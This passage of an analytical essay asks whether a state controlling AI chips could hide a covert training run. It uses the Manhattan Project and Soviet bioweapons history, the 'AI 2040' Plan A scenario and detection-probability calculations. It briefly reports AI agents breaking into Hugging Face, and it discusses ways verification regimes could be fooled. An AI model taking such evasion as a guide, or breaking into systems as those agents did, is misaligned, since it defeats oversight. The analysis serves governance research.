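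The wartime attempt to control the world's uranium is the closest precedent for a state that controls the supply of AI chips, and it did not work for long. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, having found uranium in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Much of this ore was poor, but it was good enough for making plutonium. Spies had supplied the design of a plutonium bomb. A chip monopoly should be harder to escape, because many countries have uranium in the ground but only one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines.

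Controlling a material can also draw attention to it. In 1943 Soviet buyers asked for uranium under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies. Groves let small amounts go because a refusal would have shown that uranium mattered. A state that diverted chips to a secret cluster could face a similar choice: sell fewer chips to its customers, who might notice, or slow its project. For a training run the size of Grok 4's the choice would be easy, since 145,000 H100s are less than 1% of the world's stock and few customers would notice the shortfall.

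### What half a million workers gave away

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares its plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry. Restricted Data (2013), a historian's blog about nuclear secrecy, notes that a peak figure excludes people who had already left or had not yet joined. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at more than 500,000 over five years, and the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* mentions estimates above 600,000. The largest uranium plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had its own power station of about 240 MW, slightly more than the example run would draw.

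Only senior officials and top scientists knew the Manhattan Project's purpose, but information still leaked constantly. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* cites the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people. Investigators also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the American South alarmed them by preaching about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. The ministers' source was a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Most leaks were careless talk, and the usual punishment was a reprimand.

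Congress funded the Manhattan Project but learned little more about it than the public did. Harry Truman, who had investigated war spending as a senator, received a full account only in April 1945, after he became president.

Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have understood that an American bomb was close. When the news of Hiroshima came, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones, and several of the scientists at first refused to believe it. In Japan, a committee of physicists had advised the navy in 1943 that even the United States could probably not make a bomb in time for the war. In March 1945 one of the balloon bombs that Japan launched across the Pacific hit a power line and briefly shut down the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, but nobody in Japan knew.

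Germany and Japan had few agents in America and could not photograph it from above, and their own experts thought building an atomic bomb would take too long. A rival looking for a secret AI training run today would have satellites and would already know that such runs are possible, so German and Japanese ignorance of the Manhattan Project should not encourage a state that hopes to hide a training run.

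The Americans made the opposite mistake about Germany, fearing a German bomb until late 1944, when the Alsos Mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one. Scher and colleagues mention the mission as a precedent for keeping dangerous research under control. The earlier lack of evidence had not reassured Washington, and a similar lack would probably not reassure a government that suspected a secret AI project.

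### The gap in the physics journals

The Soviet Union knew about the work almost from the start. In September 1941, a year before Groves took charge, Moscow's agents in London reported that a British committee considered a uranium bomb feasible. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, found another clue when he looked through foreign journals in a Voronezh library and noticed that American and British articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. American physicists had begun withholding such papers in 1940. Flerov concluded that the subject had become secret because it was important, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

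Flerov's method cost nothing and needed no access to America. But he could learn from it only that work was under way, and Soviet intelligence already had better information. By the end of the war, its sources had passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, began spying in Britain and continued at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1944 Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York. Both men supplied the plutonium bomb design, and having it from two separate sources helped convince Soviet leaders that it was not American disinformation.

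Meanwhile, the project's security staff believed they were keeping its secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* quotes an internal history written in 1944, which claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information. One counterintelligence agent had worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. The history was wrong, but its writers could not have known, because they could count only the spies they had noticed.

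Hall was a communist, but he also argued that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb and keep up with its progress, since nobody could take it away from other countries. Researchers in a state that controls the chip supply could have a similar motive. Some might think it dangerous for one government to control the chips, run the inspections and have a secret frontier model at once, and might tell a rival for that reason, without taking money.

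### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and transfer of biological weapons. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain became its depositaries, which keep the official text and record who has joined but do not carry out inspections. The treaty gave outsiders no right to inspect, because American and Soviet negotiators had dropped the verification rules in Britain's draft. The Soviet Union could therefore hide its programme more easily than a state that controls the supply of AI chips would be able to, since it did not need to fake any inspections.

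At its peak the Soviet programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and research institutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some belonged to the army, and Biopreparat ran the nominally civilian ones. Its managers used layers of cover stories. They told neighbours and ordinary staff that an institute did civilian research, which was partly true. They told staff with more access that it worked on defences against germ warfare, which the treaty allows. Only a small group knew that the purpose was to make weapons, including 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia.

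Scientists at the army's institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them the Americans were breaking it too. A state that controls the chip supply could easily tell its AI researchers the same about a rival, and they would have no way to check.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, because maintenance workers had not replaced a filter in a vent. The earliest report abroad appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). American analysts then returned to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. They had held this evidence for half a year, but had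 no reason to examine it closely until rumours of the outbreak drew their attention to Sverdlovsk.

Soviet officials blamed the deaths in Sverdlovsk on meat from infected animals, which was possible because anthrax was common among livestock in the region. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence, and he doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths. An American professor who had been living in the city at the time reported seeing nothing unusual. The Reagan administration also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators including Meselson eventually found that accusation unsubstantiated, which probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and Meselson called their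 explanation "completely plausible".

Meselson changed his mind after he was able to visit Sverdlovsk. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so he and his colleagues used gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to pay compensation (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). They could map where 66 patients had been in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had spent their days in a strip about four kilometres long, running from the army laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line.

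Investigators used weather data to date the leak. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. A research centre in Colorado held wind records from the local airport, so the KGB could not seize them as it could files in Sverdlovsk. The records showed that between that Monday and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.

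Even proof of the leak did not settle what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, so the work could have been defensive research. American intelligence analysts insisted that pounds had escaped, which would have pointed to weapons production. Foreign experts could have a similar argument about AI if they proved that a large training run had taken place and the state replied that it was permitted safety research.

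### Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while attending a scientific conference. The Guardian (2001) reports that for a long time he did not know his work violated the treaty, and that he repeatedly tried to turn some of it to civilian uses. The American and British governments had suspected a violation since at least 1980, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme he revealed was ten times larger than their intelligence services had estimated.

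They then kept most of what he told them secret. In May 1990 they protested to Moscow in private, because they did not want to embarrass Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and weaken him. He denied that the Soviet Union had such weapons. Foreign experts visited some of the institutes in 1991, and their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing.

The admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told President Bush that the accusations were true, and he said so publicly that May. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and he believed the KGB and the army had lied to him about the outbreak. A leader's sincere denial is weak evidence, because the people who run a secret programme may deceive their own government. In 1998 a general at the Russian defence ministry was still denying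 that the laboratory was to blame.

After the accident, the Soviet Union built a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to Wampler and Blanton. American officials discovered its full extent only in 1995, when Kazakhstan, by then independent, let them visit.

### How long it took, and what gave the programmes away

| What outsiders established | Who | What settled it | Time taken |
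|---|---|---|---|
| Work on an atomic bomb | Soviet Union | Spies | Known before the Manhattan Project began |
| Work on an atomic bomb | Germany and Japan | The bombing of Hiroshima | 3 years |
| An army laboratory caused the Sverdlovsk deaths | American intelligence | Émigré reports, then older images and intercepts | About 1 year |
| An army laboratory caused the Sverdlovsk deaths | Independent scientists | Fieldwork | 13 to 15 years |
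| The scale of the Soviet programme | American and British governments | A defector | 14½ years after the treaty took effect |
| A Soviet violation | The public | Yeltsin's admission | 17 years after the treaty took effect |

Insiders provided the best information about both programmes, and they would matter for AI too, because a spy or defector can reveal what a building is for, which satellite images and power records cannot show. But the times in the table make it doubtful that such information would arrive early enough to stop a 100-day run. The Soviet Union got information about the Manhattan Project early because it already had sympathisers inside the British government and among the scientists, and did not have to start recruiting after it became suspicious.

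The accident at Sverdlovsk helped expose the Soviet biological weapons programme because anthrax spores killed people outside the facility. Training a model releases nothing comparable, so an accident that exposed a secret AI programme would have to come from the model's behaviour, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A fire or power failure at a training site would reveal only that the site was a data centre.

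A sudden lack of journal publications would be a less useful sign today, since AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. It would be almost useless under the draft US–China agreement, which forbids publishing prohibited research, because everyone would stop publishing such research at once. Observers could watch researchers instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, to confirm that they are not working on covert projects. A state that controls the chip supply would keep the official list of its own experts and could falsify their jobs, but it would have more trouble explaining to foreign colleagues why, for example, thirty well-known engineers had stopped attending conferences and answering email.

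Some other methods did badly in both cases. Groves's count of uranium led him to expect a Soviet bomb much later than it came, and the Soviet records misled an honest expert. The suspect government arranged the 1991 visits, so it could control what the visitors saw. A state that controls the chip supply could do the same if it invited foreigners to its data centres.

### The programmes nobody found

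The historical record makes discovery look more likely than it is, because it includes only the programmes that were discovered. It would show a discovery in every case even if outsiders had found only half of all secret programmes. Historians know about Biopreparat because Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union fell apart and Russia admitted the programme. If Pasechnik had gone home from his conference, Western governments might have gone on believing the programme was a tenth of its real size. A smaller programme with no accident or defector, in a country whose government survived, might still be unknown.

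Even the known secret programmes are not fully understood. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a 900-page study that still could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it would have used them against.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because intelligence agencies do not always publish their successes. If an agency stopped a covert programme early with a private threat, historians might never hear of it. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common.

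### How many people a covert run needs

A training run needs far fewer people than these programmes did. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who guessed that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Contributor lists measure team size more directly. Kimi K2 lists 168 contributors, Qwen3 177, DeepSeek-V3 199, GPT-5 470 and Gemini 1.5 1,135. The three shortest lists are for Chinese models, whose developers had less money and hardware than OpenAI or Google.

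A secret project also needs guards and data centre staff, perhaps one or two hundred staff for a large site, but they would not have to know what the chips were training. Perhaps a few dozen officials would have to know, because they falsified the chip register or signed off the inspections. This suggests that about 200 people would know the secret if the team were small and efficient, and about 600 if it were large, compared with the 25,000 or more who worked in the Soviet programme. If the state also needed a new building, several thousand construction workers would see it, but they could believe it was an ordinary data centre.

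The state could not easily divide knowledge as finely as Groves did. An engineer who writes training code can see how many chips the job uses, whereas a worker at Oak Ridge could turn dials for two years without learning what uranium was for. Vetting is also harder. AI Frontiers notes that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so an American project would lose much of the talent if it excluded them and might struggle to complete background checks if it included them. It also quotes Dean Ball, a policy researcher, who expects engineers to join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota for a government project. Recruiting would be easier under a halt, because there would be fewer startups to join.

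The two old programmes allow a rough calculation of how often insiders talk to a foreign government. If the share of staff at Vector who knew the real purpose held across the Soviet programme, about 200 people knew it. From 1975 until Pasechnik left in 1989 they accumulated about 3,000 person-years of work, so the rate was one major defector in 3,000 person-years. Los Alamos had four known Soviet spies. Its staff grew to a few thousand, which might come to 5,000 person-years by the end of the war, or one spy in 1,250. If such events happen at random, then

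chance of at least one = 1 − e<sup>−(insiders × years ÷ person-years per spy or defector)</sup>

| Covert AI project | Insiders | Length, with preparation | At the Soviet rate | At the Los Alamos rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large team | 600 | 2 years | 33% | 62% |
| Small, efficient team | 200 | 1 year | 6% | 15% |
| Small team with AI doing most research | 50 | 1 year | 2% | 4% |

These percentages are based on five people, so they are useful only for comparing one project with another. The Soviet rate may be too high, because scientists at the army's institutes also knew about the weapons and do not seem to have been well represented at Vector. It may also be too low for a country whose researchers can travel freely, since Pasechnik needed a trip abroad to escape. The Los Alamos rate comes from a laboratory that hired hastily during a war and took on people with known communist ties.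 An informant would also have to be believed in time.

Rival governments could make whistleblowers more likely to come forward without the controlling state's consent. Members of the draft agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and any country could make the same offer on its own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests paying them, and cites an American programme for reporting financial crime that gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state could respond by forbidding its researchers to travel, but colleagues abroad would probably notice the ban.

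### If AI systems do the research

The last row of the table assumes that AI systems do most of the research, which they did not yet do by the middle of 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published that June, reports that humans remain important in AI development, but that companies are working to automate their engineers' labour and humans will probably become less important within several years. It argues that once models can do the research themselves, a violator will need only computing power and no human experts. It also warns that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

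OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 gives some idea of how a state could do research without visible hiring. About 10,000 agents found a proof within days, and no outsider could have learned of it from a change in the company's payroll. But a computer could check that proof, whereas research on AI training needs experiments, which take time and chips. People at OpenAI also still chose the problems.

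Replacing people with AI would also use some of the project's chips. By the estimate given earlier, the Navier–Stokes agents occupied between 400 and 4,100 H100s. That would be 4 to 41% of the chips at a hidden site with 10,000, enough to slow the main run, but less than half a per cent at a declared site with a million. Replacing people with AI would therefore suit a controlling state that trains in its own declared data centres much better than one that hides a small cluster in a warehouse.

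The state would also need a capable model to start from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research by AI systems becomes consequential only with access to frontier models, a lot of computing power and large datasets, so it treats the leading companies as the more immediate concern. A small country or criminal group would struggle to get all three. A state with legal power over such companies could order one to hand over its best model, but the employees who carried out the order would know that the government had it.

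Automation would do less to shrink the rest of the workforce. Technicians would still have to replace failed parts, and somebody would have to falsify the chip register and sign the inspection reports. Most technicians could work without knowing the project's purpose, as most workers at Oak Ridge did. A project might then depend on the silence of a few dozen people, about as many as knew the real purpose of the work at Vector.

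## AI 2040's Plan A: estimating the chance that a hidden project is found

*AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes an attempt to estimate the overall chance that outsiders would find a covert project, by whatever means, once governments had agreed to limit AI. Counting past spies and defectors gives only a rough idea of which projects insiders would expose. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project as a nonprofit research foundation whose 2025 scenario predicted dire outcomes from AI.

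AI 2040 follows "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview in which co-author Daniel Kokotajlo also discusses the most likely alternatives, some of them disastrous.

### What the two governments agree

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as fundamentally an arms control deal, in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. Plan A lets AI advance under supervision, unlike the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt large training runs. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critical but sympathetic review, the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while the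 world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Companies publish their methods, and the governments decide which are too dangerous to use.

Under Plan A, the United States and China each build nearly all their data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country detects a violation, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres.

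*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says that the regime would track 98.5% of chips in audited facilities called "whitesites". It estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

At these declared sites, chips would run finished models but not train new ones without approval. Plan A proposes removing the fast network between racks and capping the remaining traffic at roughly what text needs. Inspectors would wipe the machines' memory at intervals and recompute a random sample of the traffic to check that approved models had produced it. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, though training methods that communicate rarely might get round the cap. In an early test, an engineering firm needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack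 and still left more than 100 terabytes of its memory untouched.

### A hidden project with half a million chips

In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by hiding a project beneath a hydroelectric dam. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That share is at the top of the range that MIRI's researcher guessed might go undetected. One of the plan's authors cites a colleague's higher median estimate, that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and thinks the United States could probably do about as well.

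A dam is a sensible choice because it can supply the electricity and the river can carry away the heat. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's fourth building in Omaha, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 130 MW of IT power.

AI 2040 predicts that the hidden project would advance slowly, mainly because it would have so few chips. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, so everyone else would have 200 times as much computing power for it as the project has. Plan A also tries to make progress depend more on adding chips than on improving methods, since governments can guard chips but methods leak.

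In the AI Futures Project's post, superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the branch where the countries race, a year after the pause would have begun, but the covert project needs until about 2044. A reader asked why one year of work should take the project more than ten when it could read almost everyone's published methods. An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project has far less of it.

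The dates are plausible if extra chips bring diminishing returns. With 200 times fewer chips, the project takes 14 times as long, about the square root of 200. Forethought cites an estimate by the plan's authors that gives computing power a larger effect, with each tenfold increase speeding up the final stage about fivefold. At that rate the project would need about 40 years. The project may go faster in the branch because it can copy published research. One author estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to covert projects if companies published everything, but only 7% if auditors worked in near-total isolation.

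These 14 years are the time the hidden project would need to reach superintelligence, a much harder goal than the Grok 4 run, which it could repeat in about a month. Repeating that run would gain it little under Plan A, because the permitted models would be far better, but might put it ahead of everyone under a complete shutdown. One of the authors likewise thinks a project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a good deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry. The slow progress in the covert branch is therefore partly a result of how fast Plan A lets everyone else advance, and it would not carry over to a treaty like MIRI's.

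### How likely the authors think discovery is

In the AI Futures Project's reply to the reader, an author writes that by 2040 the governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to new technology such as reliable lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets. Even without that technology, he thinks it "very likely" that somebody would detect a project of this size, though he is less sure.

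The first part depends on such lie detectors being invented, which is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same discussion, an author puts the chance of this at about two-thirds in a world like Plan A's, and says that the plan doesn't depend on them. They would also help only if foreigners could question the people who knew about the project.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that they still have "substantial uncertainty". One author puts the overall risk from covert projects at about 20% in the first ten years, including cases where a project is merely on track to overtake the others and forces them to abandon the deal. The risk can therefore be sizeable even if discovery is likely, because a rival may discover the project too late to stop it calmly. The same author thinks the deal is more likely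 to fail by breaking down, which he puts at about 50% over the same period.

Some readers were less worried about covert projects than AI 2040's Plan A suggests they should be. One thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project, and that other countries would then very probably bomb it. The same reader doubted that either power would attempt one, since governments willing to sign such a deal would be afraid of AI. Another replied that frightened governments would still be tempted to cheat, because each would gain power by having a slightly better AI than the treaty allows. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for a percentage, and the 70% is one person's guess about a hypothetical scenario.

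The more serious criticism concerns declared sites. Forethought points out that a violator might compromise the verification equipment, perhaps with the help of millions of AI systems searching for weaknesses, and that discovery might take days. With as much computing power as Plan A allows, the final stage of AI development might take only a week or two, so a delay of days could be too long. Discovery also deters cheating only if the violator believes that somebody will act on it, and even a rival that noticed in time might do nothing. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would expect to lose its own, so it might prefer to start racing as well.

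Another reader asked whether verification could catch steady, deniable cheating, and quoted the plan's goal of "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". Even if inspectors met this goal, the unverified 0.1% of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 72 days.

### If the violator keeps the register

All these figures assume that two rival governments check each other. If one state kept the chip register alone, the 98.5% would be its own claim, and the state could be hiding more than the remaining 1.5%.

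An honest register that missed 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents would miss 3 million, six times as many as the covert project has in the scenario. Most of these chips would presumably be scattered among many owners, so no single cheat could collect them all. But a state that wrote the register could leave out a large block of chips it already held in one place.

Outsiders would have to compare the register with their own estimate of how many chips exist. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was 15% too low, and a 15% error in a stock of 200 million would be 30 million chips.

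A project with a larger hidden stock of chips would also finish sooner, which leaves less time for anyone to notice it. The following table illustrates this, but is not a forecast. It assumes that 100 million H100-equivalents could do the work in a year, that the time grows with the square root of the shortfall in chips, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the project each year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time needed | Chance of discovery before the end |
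|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Plan A's covert branch | 14 years | 77% |
| 3 million | The whole untracked 1.5% | 6 years | 46% |
| 30 million | A 15% error in an outside estimate | 2 years | 17% |

The confidence expressed in Plan A makes sense for the first row, where even a modest yearly chance of discovery adds up. In the last row, the same monitoring would probably miss the project. A bigger project would normally be easier to spot, so the later percentages are too low if the chips need a new site. They are more reasonable if the chips stay in declared data centres, and a state that controls the chip supply would have the least reason to move them.

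The controlling state could also avoid Plan A's other safeguards. No rival could make it build in Mongolia, and it would itself send the messages that keep its chips working. Forethought explains that the plan lets each country keep some chips at home in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The United States would hold about 80% of the stored computing power and China 8%. Inspectors have to check that these chips stay switched off, and a state that ran the inspections alone would be checking its own chips.

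### Three checks that find nothing

Outsiders will usually find no hidden project, so they need to know how much that should reassure them. The answer depends on how many of the checks could have detected one if it existed.

In a made-up example, foreign analysts think there is a 10% chance that a state has a covert project. Three checks follow: an audit of the chip register, an inspection of the declared sites, and a search by foreign satellites and spies. Each has a 50% chance of catching a real project, independently of the others, and none raises false alarms. All three find nothing.

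If 1,000 states were in the same position and 100 of them had a hidden project, the first check would miss 50 of the 100, the second would miss 25 of those, and the third would miss 12 or 13. The 900 innocent states would also pass every check. About 912 states would therefore pass all three, and the chance that any one of them had a project would be 12.5 out of 912.5, or 1.4%.

If the suspected state keeps the register and runs the inspections, those two checks will find nothing whether or not there is a project, so they carry no information. Only the foreign search counts. It misses 50 of the guilty states, which make up 5.3% of the 950 states where it finds nothing. Three clean reports have therefore reduced the suspicion by only about half.

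In general, the remaining suspicion is

(prior × chance of missing a real project) ÷ (prior × chance of missing a real project + 1 − prior)

where the prior is the suspicion before the checks. Other assumptions give other results:

| What the checks are like | Guilty states missed, out of 100 | Suspicion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 12.5 | 1.4% |
| Three independent checks, except that a fifth of projects are where none of them looks | 24 | 2.6% |
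| One independent check, two run by the suspect | 50 | 5.3% |
| One outside search that trusts the suspect's register and so catches only a quarter | 75 | 7.7% |
| No independent check | 100 | 10% |

The second row shows the effect of a shared blind spot, a fifth of projects that no check can detect. Each check still catches half of all projects, because it finds five-eighths of the rest. Ten fully independent checks would cut the suspicion to about 0.01%, but no number of checks with this blind spot could bring it below 2.2%.

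Different sources of evidence often share blind spots. A declared data centre looks like an ordinary busy building in both satellite images and electricity records, so checking both is little better than checking one for exposing a covert run there. Two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant, and analysts in different countries may miss the same sites because they start from the same public list of data centres.

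Repeating a check has the same limit. At Fordow, analysts could not learn what was inside the tunnels from more pictures of them. The 10% yearly chance in the earlier illustration is generous because observers who miss a project by misunderstanding a site may go on misunderstanding it. A 14-year search would then be much less likely to find the project than 14 independent searches.

The fourth row shows what happens if outsiders rely on the suspect's register to rule out declared sites. A dishonest register can therefore do more harm than no register.

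The 10% starting probability of a hidden project is arbitrary, and it strongly affects the result. Starting from 30%, three clean independent checks leave a 5.1% chance, and one leaves about 18%. Analysts who disagree about a state's motives will still disagree after reading the same reports. A state that controls the chip supply has an easier opportunity than most to run a secret project, which argues for starting higher, but it may also have less need for one because it already controls everyone else's chips. False alarms barely change the result. Starting from 10%, three clean results would leave a 1.6% chance instead of 1.4% if each check wrongly flagged 5% of innocent states.

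### How long chip tracking can work

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the plan assumes that governments will have about ten years before untrackable computing power becomes feasible. If the ten years begin with the deal in 2030, they end in 2040, when superintelligence is built in the scenario anyway. Developing the verification technology would take one or two of those years unless governments began before the deal.

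Improvements in hardware and software would shorten the period. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post estimates that each improves 100-fold to 1,000-fold in a decade, so a five-year pause would make computing power at uncontrolled sites 100 to 1,000 times more effective per dollar. A system that cost $1 billion at the start would then cost $1 million to $10 million. This rule of thumb implies slower software progress than most published estimates for recent years, but it assumes that research continues during the pause, which a strict treaty would try to prevent.

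Tracking also depends on having few factories to watch. Another reader in that discussion quotes a press report that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in 2025, and that the government wants it to make working chips by 2028. The prototype had not yet made any working chips. If several countries could build such machines, the register would have to cover several supply chains, and no single state could maintain it.

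Growth in computing power also makes detection harder. If a stock of 200 million H100-equivalents grew a hundredfold, 500,000 would be one chip in 40,000. To rule out a hidden stock of that size, inspectors would have to account for 99.9975% of the world's chips, compared with 99.75% in 2029. Plan A accepts this because the permitted projects would also be growing, so the same 500,000 chips would fall further behind them every year. That is reassuring about a race to superintelligence, but less reassuring to a government that fears what today's frontier models could do in the wrong hands, because the hidden chips could still train one.

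The violator's position may also weaken over time. One reader expects untracked computing power to shrink as hiding chips becomes more shameful, officials change, owners sell to buy-back schemes and intelligence agencies accumulate evidence. Chips also wear out. A reader who doubted the covert branch understood that most fail after about five years of use. If chips last five years on average and fail at random, only about 30,000 of 500,000 (6%) would still work after 14 years. The hidden project would need a steady supply of new ones, and each delivery would give the inspectors at the chip plants another chance to notice.

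A controlling state could hide such deliveries. But once untrackable chips became feasible, it could no longer use its register to learn what other countries were training, and they could begin covert runs of their own. A controlling state that wanted a secret lead would therefore have reason to train early, while it could still track nearly everyone else's chips.
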